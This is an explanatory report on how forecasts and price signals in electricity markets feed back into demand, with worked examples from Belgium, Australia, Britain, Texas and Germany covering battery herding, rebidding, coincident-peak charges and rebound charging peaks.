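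Roozbehani and colleagues also simulated single days with an average demand of about 4 GW. In a market that kept 70 percent of the original fixed demand and exposed the rest to real-time prices, volatility was 2.3 times as high as without real-time pricing. In another market, which kept only 7.5 percent of the fixed demand and had a steeper cost curve, it was 51 times as high. The simulations use invented curves, so these figures illustrate how much the feedback loop could raise volatility rather than measure its effect in a real market. The model also leaves out congested power lines and limits on generators, and it assumes that consumers adjust fully within one interval. The researchers expect slower adjustment to make the market more stable.

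Charging consumers after the interval, once the operator knows actual demand, does not remove the problem. Consumers then have to predict the price themselves, and if they all expect the last price to repeat, prices follow the same equation as before. Knowing the demand curve would remove the problem. If consumers submitted bids, the operator could solve for $71.43 directly. Retailers have a reason to estimate the curve even without bids. *The overlooked price feedback* (2026) points out that retailers who ignore how their customers' batteries react buy too little energy for the cheap hours and pay for the shortfall at imbalance prices.

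### Batteries that follow the Belgian imbalance price

Belgium's grid operator, Elia, publishes a new imbalance price every minute and encourages companies to react to it. When the country is short of power, the price is usually high, and a company that supplies more than it scheduled receives that price for the extra power. This extra power allows Elia to buy less from its reserves.

Companies, however, settle their accounts at a final price, which Elia calculates for each quarter-hour from all the reserves it used in that period. The price it publishes each minute is a running estimate based on the reserves used so far. If batteries discharge because the estimate is high, Elia needs fewer reserves and the final price may fall, making the estimate self-defeating.

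Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues (2026), in *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*, simulated the effect of more batteries reacting to this signal. They added the response of hypothetical batteries to Belgium's imbalances for each minute of 2023, and used the bids that reserve providers had made. Every minute, the simulator covers the remaining imbalance with the cheapest suitable reserves and computes a price, which reaches the batteries two minutes late. Each battery discharges at full power if the price is above an upper threshold, charges at full power if it is below a lower one, and otherwise does nothing. This rule doesn't account for the battery's own effect on the price or for what other batteries will do.

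With 200 MW of these batteries, Elia's balancing costs were about 12.5 percent lower than without them. Above 200 MW the savings shrank, and at 450 MW and above the costs were higher than with no added batteries.

The reason is herding. Suppose that the country is 100 MW short and 60 MW of batteries react to the high price. The shortage falls to 40 MW. If 300 MW of batteries react instead, the shortage becomes a surplus of 200 MW. The price drops, the batteries learn of it two minutes later and all start charging, and now the country is 400 MW short. (Real swings would be less regular, since owners choose different thresholds and the published price reflects the whole quarter-hour so far.)

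If those 300 MW of batteries spend equal time charging and discharging, the average imbalance is still a shortage of 100 MW, the same as without them. Bruninx and colleagues also found in their simulation that adding batteries clearly changed the distribution of one-minute imbalances but hardly changed the distribution of 15-minute averages. Elia has to balance the grid from moment to moment, but companies pay for their average imbalance over 15 minutes, so the settlement price does not properly reflect the swings.

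Battery owners have little reason to stop. Their profit per megawatt fell steeply as capacity grew to about 200 MW and more slowly after that, but it was still positive at 450 MW and above, before grid fees. At 100 MW and above, the most cautious owners earned more than those with a medium appetite for risk. Bruninx and colleagues suggest that cautious owners earned more because they wait for more extreme prices, when an overshoot is less likely.

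The price formula had some effect on costs. Under the current formula, the price stays flat while the imbalance is within 25 MW of zero and can jump just outside that range. Elia has proposed one formula that smooths the jump and another that averages the prices of the reserves used, which makes extreme prices rarer. The averaging formula gave the lowest costs from 300 MW of batteries upwards, while the other two did better with fewer batteries because their stronger price signals drew a larger response. Under all three, costs fell and then rose as battery capacity grew. A smoother price does not by itself produce a smoother response when each battery still switches between full power and nothing.

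The 200 and 450 MW figures are not limits for today's Belgian grid. The simulator adjusts reserves every minute, whereas Elia does so every four seconds. The simulator also leaves out reserve sharing with neighbouring countries, which Belgium joined after 2023, and simplifies how Elia decides when to call on reserves. The batteries' thresholds come from 2022 prices and never change, although real owners could learn to anticipate each other. Bruninx and colleagues suggest that Elia could require batteries to change their output along a set curve, or penalise those that contribute to large overshoots.

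### Australia's pre-dispatch forecasts

In Australia, generators react to price forecasts by changing their offers, and the market operator then computes new forecasts from the changed offers. The National Electricity Market covers five regions in eastern and southern Australia and sets a price for each region every five minutes. Its operator, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), publishes "pre-dispatch" forecasts of those prices. According to *Uncertainty Discounting in Deterministic Black Box Price Predictions for Energy Arbitrage* (2025), AEMO updates one set of forecasts, covering the next hour, every five minutes and another, covering up to 40 hours ahead, every half-hour. Both sets give a single price for each period, with no range of uncertainty.

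AEMO's *Pre-dispatch procedure* (2025) describes how the half-hourly forecasts are calculated. Each generator offers power in several price bands, and AEMO combines these bids with network limits and forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine. It publishes the resulting prices and estimates of how they would change if demand were higher or lower by set amounts. Generators cannot change their band prices after 12:30 pm on the day before, but they can "rebid" by moving power between bands. *Do LLM-derived text features improve electricity price forecasts beyond document activity?* (2026) notes that they can do this until dispatch, when AEMO tells them how much to produce.

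The forecast is the price that would result if nobody changed their bid again. AEMO publishes it partly to help participants make informed decisions, and warns that rebidding can make it considerably less accurate. The Australian Energy Council's *Scheduling and ahead markets*, written from the industry's side, counts 92 rounds of forecasting and rebidding before dispatch and says they converge towards the best outcome. Prakash, a researcher at the University of New South Wales, calls these figures forecasts only loosely because the system is meant to change them.

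Bids can account for some reactions in advance. If a gas plant that starts within minutes needs $300 per MWh and bids $300, AEMO's calculation already includes what the plant will do at any price. The operator of a plant that takes hours to start has to use the forecast to decide whether to run it. Suppose demand will be 1,020 MW, other generators offer 1,000 MW at up to $100, and the next offer is at $10,000. If the forecast is $10,000, the operator of a slow 30 MW plant starts it, and the price ends up at $100. If the forecast is $100, the operator leaves it off, and the price ends up at $10,000. Neither forecast comes true, for the same reason as with the factories that all react at 49 GW.

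### Why forecast price spikes vanish

The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) counts half-hours in which the price differed significantly from the forecast made four or 12 hours earlier. The weekly average rose from 60 in 2012 (AER, 2013) to 199 in 2018 (AER, *Electricity report*, 2019). By 2020 it had reached 233. These counts include spikes that were not forecast as well as forecast spikes that did not occur, so they cannot show how often a forecast spike fails to occur.

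The AER's *Electricity Report* (2021) for 12 to 18 September 2021 divides that week's 276 misses by direction and main cause.

| Main cause | Price above forecast | Price below forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the demand forecast | 25% | 48% |
| Change in the amount or price of power offered | 10% | 9% |
| Network | 0% | 0% |
| Combination | 2% | 5% |

Prices came in below the forecast more often than above it, but changed offers were the main cause of only about a fifth of all misses. That share does not establish how much the forecasts contributed to the misses. Changed offers include those caused by breakdowns unrelated to the forecast, and errors in the demand forecast could arise because large users saw a high price forecast and cut back.

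Two evenings from that week show the difference between a reaction to the forecast and new information. On 15 September in South Australia, AEMO forecast a price of A$380 per MWh four hours ahead for the half-hour labelled 6:30 pm, but the actual price was A$289. Demand was close to the forecast. One company had moved 46 MW from A$13,112 to the lowest permitted price because of a network constraint, and another had added 16 MW at that lowest price "due to forecast prices". The AER names both changes as reasons for the lower price, but only the second was explicitly a reaction to the forecast. Two days earlier in Queensland, the price was A$263 against a forecast of A$190. A generating unit had broken down, which removed 171 MW of the cheapest offers, and bottlenecks between regions also raised the price.

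Reactions to a forecast can also raise the price. Energy Magazine's *AER releases report on energy price peaks* says that in a period after the Liddell coal power station closed, rebidding contributed to most of the high prices the AER examined. Most of those rebids had technical causes, such as units that failed to start, but some generators changed their bids because forecast prices had fallen. If generators withdraw power because the forecast price is low, the forecast helps to push the actual price above it.

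Market power is a third explanation. A generator that rivals cannot replace at short notice may first offer power at a low price, which keeps the forecast low, and then rebid it at a high price just before dispatch. The Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the market's rules, found in its options paper *National Electricity Amendment (Bidding in good faith) Rule 2014* (2014) that late rebids quite often responded to forecast price spikes and reduced the expected volatility. It also found that recent late rebids in Queensland and South Australia had caused spikes, particularly towards the end of half-hour trading periods.

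The timing mattered because the market then paid everyone the average price over the half-hour. Five intervals at A$50 followed by one at A$13,000 averaged about A$2,208, and by then large users had no time to cut back. Since October 2021 the market has settled each five-minute interval separately, so a late spike no longer raises the price of the preceding 25 minutes. In a later assessment, the AEMC concluded that rebidding generally helps the market and is a problem only where a few generators dominate.

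Some forecast spikes might vanish even if nobody reacted to them. Sinclair, Shepley and Hajati write in *Learning the Grid* (2025) that generators typically bid high at first, then lower their bids as dispatch approaches to be sure of selling their power. Forecasts therefore often start high and then fall. A model can learn this bidding pattern. Theirs, which takes AEMO's forecasts as inputs, predicted prices in New South Wales more accurately than AEMO did at horizons from two to 16 hours. But if many generators used such a model to set their bids, the pattern it had learned could change.

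Large errors are rare but account for most of the average error. *A probabilistic forecast methodology for volatile electricity prices* (2023) found that AEMO's day-ahead forecasts in 2021 had a median absolute error of about A$18 per MWh and a mean of A$224. One false forecast of a price spike can lead a battery owner to hold back energy all afternoon. In *Balance of Power*, Prakash simulated batteries that planned their charging from AEMO's forecasts. They earned between 6 and about 50 percent less than they could have with perfect foresight. He also found that large errors were becoming more frequent and more severe, and suggested that rebidding was partly responsible.

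The batteries' own bids may be part of that cause. On 4 June 2023, owners at times offered more than half of the available battery capacity at A$10,000 or more. Batteries and other plants tend to move power into lower price bands when prices are high. A forecast computed before they do so can show a price spike that their next bids remove. Prakash recommends that AEMO compute its forecasts more often and that policymakers consider stricter limits on participation, which might discourage bids that make the forecasts swing.

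### Choosing a demand forecast for its cost

Unlike Australian generators, which submit their new plans before dispatch, customers who respond to prices submit none, so the operator discovers their reaction only when demand arrives. *Decision-Focused Learning under Decision Dependent Uncertainty for Power Systems with Price-Responsive Demand*, by Ellinas, Kekatos and Tsaousoglou of Purdue University and the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), addresses this problem. The researchers looked for the demand forecast that leads to the lowest final cost, whether or not it is accurate.

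An example shows why the two can differ. In the earlier market, consumers use 1,000 − 4p MW and the price p is 0.1 times predicted demand. Suppose the weather also adds or subtracts 20 MW with equal probability. The most accurate forecast is 714 MW, which is right on average but leaves the operator 20 MW short half the time and 20 MW over the other half. If each megawatt of shortage costs $1,000 and each megawatt of unneeded capacity costs $100, the average cost is $11,000.

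A forecast of 729 MW raises the price by about $1.40 and lowers average demand to 709 MW. Demand then varies between 689 and 729 MW, so the operator is never short, and the average cost is $2,000. This forecast is 20 MW too high on average and has twice the squared error of the accurate one. The operator has to raise the forecast by only 14 MW to cover a 20 MW risk, because the higher price lowers average demand by the other 6 MW.

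The operator uses the cost of running the grid as its loss instead of squared error. The forecast that leads to the lowest cost is therefore performatively optimal for that loss, in the terminology of performative prediction.

Ellinas and colleagues studied a more realistic version on a standard test system. The day before, the operator feeds a demand forecast into a program that decides which power stations to start and sets the prices. Customers then move consumption from expensive periods to cheap ones, changing their use in any period by up to 20 percent without reducing the total. In real time, the operator can change the output of the stations it has started but cannot start others. Some customers lose power if the running stations cannot produce enough, and wind or solar power is wasted if those stations cannot reduce their output far enough.

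When the operator planned with the standard forecast, customers' reactions to prices systematically disrupted the plan. The operator expected a spike in demand in the second of six periods, so the price rose and customers moved their use to other periods. It expected low demand in the third period, but the low price led customers to use more. By the fourth period, the few stations running could not reduce their output fast enough, and the operator had to waste renewable power.

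To find a better forecast, Ellinas and colleagues simulated the whole chain of events for 100 randomly chosen forecasts. They then used a statistical model of the results to choose 20 more, one at a time. The best forecast they found led the operator to start more power stations, but smaller ones. These cost more to run, but they could operate at lower output and so cope better with changes in demand.

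The system's average cost over 15 simulated days was $790,896 with the standard forecast and $658,302 with the chosen one, a saving of 17 percent. It would have been $601,124 if the operator had known exactly how customers would respond and planned for it. The size of the saving is uncertain, since a comparison of search methods in the same paper gives savings of 23 to 55 percent. Savings were larger when customers were more flexible. They were smaller when the operator planned 24 periods instead of six, possibly because planning more periods makes the search harder.

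Ellinas and colleagues, citing a report from California, note that grid operators already adjust their forecasts based on experience to lower costs. Wind and solar farms can also bias forecasts of their own output, but to increase their own profits. Searching systematically for the forecast that minimizes costs would be slow and costly on a live grid. Each of the simulation's 120 trials would take a real day, and a poor forecast could leave customers without power on some of those days.

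## Warnings of peak demand that move the peak

Under a coincident-peak charge like Ontario's, customers do not know which hours will count until the billing period is over, so they rely on forecasts to decide when to cut their load. If enough of them act on the same forecast, the peak moves to another hour or day.

Texas pays for its high-voltage network through a charge of this kind. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid, finds the 15-minute interval with the highest demand in each month from June to September. A customer's average load across these four intervals, called the four coincident peaks (4CP), sets its transmission charge for the following year. *Gaming on Coincident Peak Shaving* (Chen, Sethuraman and Xu, 2025) gives the 2024 rate as about $66.76 per kilowatt-year. At that rate, a data centre that draws 100 MW in all four intervals pays about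 $6.7 million, while one that switches off for the same four intervals, a total of one hour, pays nothing.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets*, write the charge for a single peak as

c_i = C × x_i(t*) / S(t*)

Here C is the total cost of the network, t* is the peak interval, x_i(t*) is customer i's load in that interval, and S(t*) is the total load of all customers in that interval. Customers can lower their own share by cutting x_i(t*), but the network still costs C, so the others pay more. If flexible users lower the peak from 85 to 80 GW, everyone else's charge rises by about 6 percent.

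Missing a peak costs a customer far more than cutting load on a day that turns out not to matter. Dowling and Zhang (2019) explain in *Mitigation of Coincident Peak Charges via Approximate Dynamic Programming* that operators therefore tend to warn of every period with a reasonable chance of being the peak, and customers grow tired of responding. Dowling and Zhang suggest that a small customer should instead keep updating the odds of a new peak. If load has already been very high that month, a new record is unlikely and the customer can keep working, but it should be more careful if the highest load so far is modest. In their simulations, a small neural network that followed this logic did better than treating every risky hour alike. The method assumes that the customer is too small to affect total load, which no longer holds if many customers use it.

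### Britain's Triad warnings

Until 2023, large users in Great Britain paid for the transmission network according to their average consumption in three half-hours called Triads. These were the three half-hours of highest demand between November and February that were at least ten days apart. National Grid, which then ran the system, calculated them in March, as Apollo Energy's *National Grid announce Triad periods for winter 2016/17* explains. During the winter, energy suppliers warned their customers when a Triad was likely.

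The suppliers knew that these warnings could be self-defeating. In *Triads came early in 2019 and our warning service predicted them*, McMillen of the supplier SSE wrote that if many consumers respond to a warning, demand that day can fall below demand on days that seemed less risky. SSE warned its customers before all three Triads of winter 2019–20. That record is hard to judge without the number of false alarms, because a supplier that issued a warning every evening would have the same record.

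National Grid had to forecast how much load customers would shed, although it could not measure this directly. It saw demand only where local networks joined the transmission system. A factory that stopped its machines therefore looked the same as one that started its own diesel generator. The company's energy forecasting manager, Caplin, in *Customer Demand Management*, describes how it adjusted the forecast by hand:

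1. At 5 pm the day before, forecasters made a first estimate of Triad avoidance from expected demand. They left it out of the published forecast.
2. They revised the estimate after that evening's peak and included it in the figures published from 9 pm.
3. The next morning, they revised it again once they had received the suppliers' Triad warnings.

From 9 pm onwards, National Grid's published forecast thus allowed for the expected response. Estimating the actual response afterwards was "Art not science!", according to Caplin's slide. The forecasters compared the evening's demand curve with that of a similar day without avoidance, after adjusting both for local wind and solar power. They then combined the difference with the part of the forecasting model's error that they could not otherwise explain.

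The forecasters had assumed a response of 1.2 GW for winter 2015–16. National Grid's *Winter Review* (2016) reports an actual response of 0.7 to 1.5 GW on most avoidance days and up to 2 GW on the days of highest demand. Customers responded on 35 days, up from 24 the winter before. The winter's weather-corrected peak was 52.3 GW, 1 GW below the forecast. National Grid attributed the gap mainly to customers cutting their load and small local generators running more. National Grid's *Winter Review and Consultation* (2017) reports that the response again reached 2 GW the following winter, and that customers responded on 48 days.

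A response of this size could easily change which day became a Triad. In November 2015, the supplier EDF Energy issued red alerts for Monday 23 and Tuesday 24, which meant it put the chance of a Triad above 20 percent. For Wednesday 25 it issued only an amber alert, which meant a chance of 7 to 20 percent. The Triad fell on Wednesday between 5 and 5:30 pm, when demand exceeded Monday's peak by less than 1 MW. EDF Energy's *The silver lining in last year's Triad shift?* suggests that businesses cut their load more in response to the red alerts than to the amber one. A customer that reacted only to red alerts would have paid for its full Wednesday load.

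EDF's explanation is plausible, because the red alerts needed to draw only a megawatt or so more than the amber one, out of a total response of hundreds of megawatts. But a slight change in the weather could have made the same difference. The margin was so small that the result depended on how National Grid measured demand. Its *Winter Review*, which uses operational meters, places this Triad on Monday, at 48.6 GW. (Nor does a red alert without a Triad show that the forecast was bad, since the alert may itself have lowered the peak.)

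EDF advised customers to stop picking days and to cut their use between 5 and 6 pm throughout late November to early February. That would not have fully protected them, because the same winter had the first Triad ever outside that hour and the latest ever in the season, on 15 February.

Britain ended most of this by changing the network charge. The energy regulator, Ofgem, was concerned that users who could not cut their load were paying a growing share of network costs. According to SSE Energy Solutions' *Triad warnings have ended*, most of the charge since April 2023 has been a fixed daily amount per site, based on the size of its connection. The part that depends on Triads is zero in many areas, and SSE no longer sends warnings. Few businesses now have a reason to react to a forecast winter peak, although forecasters can still predict one just as well.

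### Texas and Ontario

Chen and colleagues cite a review of the 2023 Texas market, which estimated that the 4CP charge lowered demand at the peaks by 3,500 MW. Relative to the size of each grid, this is fairly similar to the responses in Britain and Ontario.

| | Britain, 2015–16 | Texas, 2023 | Ontario, September 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaks that set the charge | Three half-hours, at least ten days apart | Four 15-minute intervals, one in each summer month | The five highest hours of the year |
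| Estimated response | Up to 2 GW | 3.5 GW | Over 1.5 GW |
| Share of the demand expected without it | About 4% | About 4% | About 6% |

Chen and colleagues value the Texas response at $234.5 million a year in savings, which is the 3,500 MW multiplied by the charge of $67 per kilowatt. This is the amount that customers who cut their load avoided paying. Other customers had to make up most or all of it, because the cost of the existing network did not change.

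Zhang and colleagues cite research on Ontario which found that, even with the best prediction methods, customers had to cut their load ten or more times to avoid certain peaks.

In June 2024, many of the most flexible electricity users in Texas did not cut their load during the month's peak because they thought it had already happened. Grid Status' *ERCOT's 4CP Summer Demand Roller Coaster Takes Off as Storage Flips Outcomes* reports that companies generally believed demand on Thursday 27 June had set the peak. Many large users kept cutting their load for the next few days, but nearly all of them stopped on Sunday 30 June. The peak came at 5:45 pm that day, the first 4CP peak to fall on a Sunday.

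Batteries also made the peak harder to identify. ERCOT subtracts battery charging when it determines the peak, but most companies were watching total load. Batteries were drawing more than 500 MW on Thursday and only 63 MW on Sunday. Excluding that charging, Sunday's load was 230 MW higher than Thursday's, although it ranked only 33rd for the month on ERCOT's live readings. Texas already had a handful of Bitcoin mines each large enough to have moved the peak by switching off. Running through the Sunday peak cost a 100 MW site about $1.7 million in transmission charges, but a site that avoided the other three peaks still saved $5 million.

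These cuts may also come at the wrong time of day. ERCOT's *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response* (2026) cites consultants who found that the 4CP charge drives most of the demand response in Texas, but its peaks do not match the highest peaks in net load (load minus wind and solar power). Grid Status explains that total load usually peaks while solar output is still high. Prices rise later, as the sun goes down.

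The Texas legislature has told the state's Public Utility Commission to review the method and amend its rules by 31 December 2026. The commission has also proposed a different kind of charge for large new users such as data centres. *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?* (Masum, 2026) reports that each customer would state in advance how much power it wants, and this amount would set a minimum for its bills for at least 20 years. To the extent that the minimum covers transmission, these customers would gain less by avoiding the peaks.

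### Two firms that keep choosing the same hour

Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show how customers who all try to avoid the peak can fail to lower it. Two firms each need the same amount of power in one of two hours. Suppose each firm needs 5 GW and all other customers together use 40 GW in each hour.

If both firms choose the first hour, load is 50 GW in that hour and 40 GW in the next. Each firm then pays 5/50, or 10 percent, of the network's cost. Each would pay less by moving to the second hour, but if both move, the peak moves with them, and they can keep switching forever without lowering it.

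Both firms would be better off if they chose different hours. Load would then be 45 GW in each hour, and since the charge covers all tied hours, each firm's share would be 5/90, or 5.6 percent. Neither would want to move, because joining the other would raise its share to 10 percent. This outcome is therefore stable, but firms that react to each other at the same time never reach it.

With unequal background load, there may be no stable outcome, even if the firms can split their use between the hours. Suppose everyone else uses 44 GW in the first hour and 40 GW in the second. To level the total at 47 GW, the two firms together must use 3 GW in the first hour and 7 GW in the second. If they split this evenly, each uses 1.5 GW and then 3.5 GW, and pays 5/94, or 5.3 percent. But a firm that moves a tiny amount of load into the first hour makes that hour the only peak, and then pays for 1.5 GW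 out of 47, or about 3.2 percent. The other firm now gains by moving load out of the first hour, which can make the second hour the peak. In this example, every pair of plans leaves at least one firm with a reason to change.

This instability disappears if the difference in background load between the two hours is at least as large as the firms' combined use. The firms then move all their use out of the busier hour, but that hour remains the peak. Most grids have been in this position because flexible load was small. Zhang and colleagues expect large data centres and similar users to push grids towards the unstable case.

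### The Texas simulation

To see how this might happen on a real grid, Zhang and colleagues used demand and prices from ERCOT's peak day in 2023. They assumed 5,000 MW of the load was flexible, close to the roughly 4,500 MW of large flexible users in Texas that year. In the main runs, five identical users drew 1,000 MW each. Each user could cut its load to zero in any 15-minute interval, but its load could not exceed a cap and its total energy use over the day had to stay the same. Every 15 minutes, the users revised their plans for the rest of the day.

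The researchers compared two ways of reacting. Under best-response dynamics, each user chooses the plan that would cost it least if the others repeated their latest plans. Under fictitious play, each user responds to all the plans the others have made so far. The table summarises runs with two to 15 users and caps 20, 50 or 80 percent above their average load.

| What users respond to | Average cut in the peak | Best case | Worst case |
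|---|---|---|---|
| The others' latest plans | 2.15% | 5.42% | Peak rises by 1.08% |
| The others' past plans, averaged | 5.53% | 5.85% | 4.91% |

The network charge in the simulation implies a peak of about 85 GW, so a 5.85 percent cut is about 5 GW. Users who responded to averaged behaviour therefore removed nearly all the flexible load from the peak in their best runs. Averaging reduces overshooting here, as it does when a grid operator publishes the average of past peaks.

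The peak rose when users responded to the latest plans and each user's load was capped at 20 percent above its average. Under that cap, a user that stops drawing power for one hour must spread the missing energy over at least five other hours, so it has little freedom to avoid hours of high demand. If all the users choose the same interval, they can add up to 1,000 MW to it. The largest increase, about 900 MW, was close to that limit. When the cap was 80 percent above average load, responding to the latest plans lowered the peak by about 4.2 percent. The number of users made little difference when total flexible load stayed the same, except under the middle cap, where results were mixed for users who followed the latest plans.

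Zhang and colleagues also tested users who had to choose from a fixed list of plans. One list let them shut down completely for up to three hours of the day. The other let them cut all or half of their load in any of the four busiest hours. Peaks were lower with the second list, and averaging past behaviour clearly beat following the latest plans only with that list. The researchers attribute the improvement to the smaller steps, but the second list also limited cuts to the busiest hours, which may explain part of it.

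The percentages are not forecasts for the Texas grid, because the simulation treats ERCOT's 2023 demand as if it did not already reflect cuts by customers trying to avoid the charge, and because real users cannot see each other's plans. The researchers suggest that grid operators could produce a similar effect by publishing a rolling average of the probability that each interval will be the peak. They infer this from how well fictitious play worked and did not simulate such a signal.

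### Naive and response-aware alerts

In practice, many users follow an alert instead of modelling each other. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with two providers, each of which ranks the eight intervals most likely to be the peak. Users shut down completely in the top two intervals and halve their load in the third and in three of the remaining five, chosen at random. They move the lost consumption to the cheapest intervals.

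The naive provider ranks intervals by the load expected if nobody reacts. The response-aware provider ranks them by the load expected if everyone follows the naive alert. When everyone followed the naive alert, the original peak fell, but new peaks appeared near the flagged intervals. (Home batteries can create a similar rebound peak when they all charge in the same cheap hour.) The response-aware alert targeted these new peaks. Peak load fell most when some users followed one provider and the rest followed the other.

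As a simplified example, suppose users receive one warning per day and can cut 5 GW of load at either 5 pm or 6 pm, but not both. Without any reaction, load would be 85 GW at 5 pm and 84 GW at 6 pm.

| Who follows which alert | Load at 5 pm | Load at 6 pm | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the naive alert for 5 pm | 80 | 84 | 84 |
| Everyone follows the response-aware alert for 6 pm | 85 | 79 | 85 |
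| 3 GW follow the naive alert and 2 GW the response-aware one | 82 | 82 | 82 |

The response-aware provider is right about 6 pm only while most users follow its competitor. It accounts for how users react to the naive alert but not for how they react to its own, so its advice becomes less accurate as it gains customers. The simulated alerts are less fragile than this example because they cover more intervals. Zhang and colleagues report that response-aware alerts improve on naive ones.

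A single provider could produce the same result as the mixed audience by warning customers who control 60 percent of the flexible load of a 5 pm peak and those who control the other 40 percent of a 6 pm peak. It would need to know how much load its customers control and what other providers are telling theirs. Zhang and colleagues regard grid operators' published load forecasts as naive signals, though National Grid's late-evening forecasts, which included Triad avoidance, were an exception.

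### A model in which the peak settles

Chen and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion with a model in which customers who each minimise their own costs produce the same peak as a central planner who minimises their total cost. Each customer can shift load between two periods, at a cost that rises with the square of the amount shifted, and pays a fixed price for its load in the busier period.

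If shifting is expensive, customers stop before they have moved the peak, and their choices are exactly those of the planner. If it is cheap enough, each customer evens out its own use. One of the paper's examples has two such customers, who can be called A and B:

| | A's load, off-peak and peak | B's load, off-peak and peak | Total, off-peak and peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before shifting | 3 and 10 | 6 and 3 | 9 and 13 |
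| Central planner | 4.33 and 8.67 | 6.67 and 2.33 | 11 and 11 |
| Each customer for itself | 6.5 and 6.5 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 11 and 11 |

Total load is level in both solutions, but the customers shift much more of it than the planner would. B even moves load into the original peak period, because using the same amount in both periods protects B whichever one turns out to be the peak. Including the cost of shifting, the customers together pay 12.5 percent more than they would under the planner.

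The two models differ mainly in how much of the load is flexible. In both, when two periods tie for the peak, a flexible customer that uses less in one of them gains by making that period the peak, so the tie can last only if each flexible customer uses the same amount in both. In Chen and colleagues' model, all load is flexible, so the total is level once every customer has evened out its own use. In Zhang and colleagues' model, most of the load does not respond, and its peak remains even after the flexible customers have evened out their use.

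Chen and colleagues also claim an equilibrium for the mixed case, in which shifting costs are low enough for some customers to even out their use but too high for others. Their own example contradicts this. When B has higher shifting costs, their solution has A using 6 in the first period and 7 in the second, and B using 5 and 4, so the total is again 11 in both periods. In the model, the first period counts as the peak when there is a tie, and B's total cost is 5.5. If B moves another 0.01 into the second period, that period becomes the peak and B's cost falls to about 4.5. B can therefore gain by changing its plan, so the solution is not an equilibrium. This matters because Chen and colleagues expect the mixed case to become more common as the number of customers grows.

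The researchers also applied the model to the 136 participants in the 2024 Texas scheme. The peak was the same as under a central planner, and the customers' total cost was mostly within 5 percent of the planner's. But the researchers had to invent the costs of shifting demand, and they note that their choice put the simulation in the favourable case. The simulated customers also saved about $651 million in coincident-peak charges compared with the actual scheme. This saving depends on the price per kilowatt staying fixed when everyone cuts demand, but Texas would have to raise the price to recover the cost of the network.

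The models also differ in how customers adjust. Chen and colleagues' customers approach the equilibrium through many small changes, with step sizes chosen to make the process converge. Zhang and colleagues' users can rearrange the whole rest of their day at once and pay only the price of energy. Zhang and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the charge is far higher than ordinary energy prices and that Bitcoin mines and batteries can change their load quickly. Each interval also passes only once, so users cannot correct a mistake afterward. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, with six customers, total load became level only after about 120 rounds of adjustment. Texas sets four peaks a year, so at one round per peak this would take 30 summers, although customers can also learn from the other hot days on which they cut their load.

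## Charging of electric vehicles and home batteries

Software that charges a home battery acts on every price it receives, whereas a factory manager can ignore a peak warning. On a tariff that follows the hourly wholesale price, the software reads the next day's prices, picks the cheapest hours of the night and charges at full power until the battery is full. Software in neighboring homes reads the same prices and picks the same hours. If enough batteries charge at once, they create a rebound peak, which is a new peak in load at an hour when demand used to be low.

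Hirth (2026) works through a German example in *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks*. A hundred homes share one transformer, which connects them to the wider grid. Without batteries, their load peaks at 169 kilowatts (kW) on a February evening. At 4 am on 10 January, the cheapest hour of that night, they use 78 kW. If 50 of the homes charge batteries at 4 kW each during that hour, the load rises by 200 kW to 278 kW. Charging 23 batteries is enough to exceed the February peak.

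A load forecast based on earlier winters would put that hour at 78 kW, which is 200 kW too low. Retraining helps once the new behaviour shows up in the data. *A Behavior-Guided Online Probabilistic Forecasting Method for Electric vehicle Charging Loads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on records from ten charging stations. The model describes each station's usual charging with seven numbers, such as the average load and the hour of the peak. It compares these with the same numbers for the past seven days and adjusts its forecast to the difference. Its mean squared error was 15.3 percent lower than that of the best competing model one hour ahead, and 16.8 percent lower four hours ahead. But a model of this kind adjusts only after behaviour has begun to change, so it would not predict a new night-time peak on the day a new tariff starts.

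A corrected forecast also changes the demand it predicts. Once retailers expect every such grid to draw 278 kW at 4 am, they buy more power for that hour, which raises its price and leads some batteries to charge at another time.

### What happens when prices respond

Most research leaves this last step out. The energy economist Lion Hirth reviewed 18 earlier simulations of home batteries for *The overlooked price feedback* and found that none let charging affect the price. That is reasonable for a single street, whose batteries cannot move the German price, but not for a whole country. If half of Germany's homes in one- and two-family houses had a 4 kW battery, the batteries could together draw 38 GW. National net load fell to less than half that, 17 GW, on one December night in the 2025 data.

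Hirth simulated a year in a grid of 100 homes twice. In one version, prices are the actual German day-ahead prices of 2025, and battery charging does not affect them. In the other, the price rises with the cube of national net load, which includes battery charging in 190,000 identical grids. A program then searches for prices and charging plans such that the charging produces those prices and no owner can save money by charging differently. These prices are the fixed-point forecast.

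The table shows how much the peak in power drawn from the grid changes when half of the households own a battery or an electric vehicle. Peak here means the average load in the busiest 1 percent of hours. The last row comes from a companion paper, *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026).

| | Fixed prices | Responsive prices |
|---|---|---|
| Home batteries | +83% | −6% |
| Electric vehicles | +324% | +24% |
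| Electric vehicles, adjusted for the electricity they add | +260% | +5% |

The two rows for vehicles show almost the same result. The cars raise total consumption by 18 percent, so a 24 percent higher peak is only 5 percent higher relative to consumption (1.24 / 1.18 = 1.05). The adjusted figure is useful for comparing grid costs per kilowatt-hour, but a transformer has to carry the unadjusted load.

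Responsive prices lower the peak in two ways. Charging raises the price in the cheapest hours until other hours are just as cheap, so each battery charges more slowly and for longer. The gap between cheap and expensive hours also narrows, so buying power at night to sell the next day is profitable less often. Batteries then mostly store power from their owners' solar panels, at times that differ from house to house. In the simulation, the whole fleet charged or discharged at full power in 169 hours of the year with fixed prices and seven with responsive ones.

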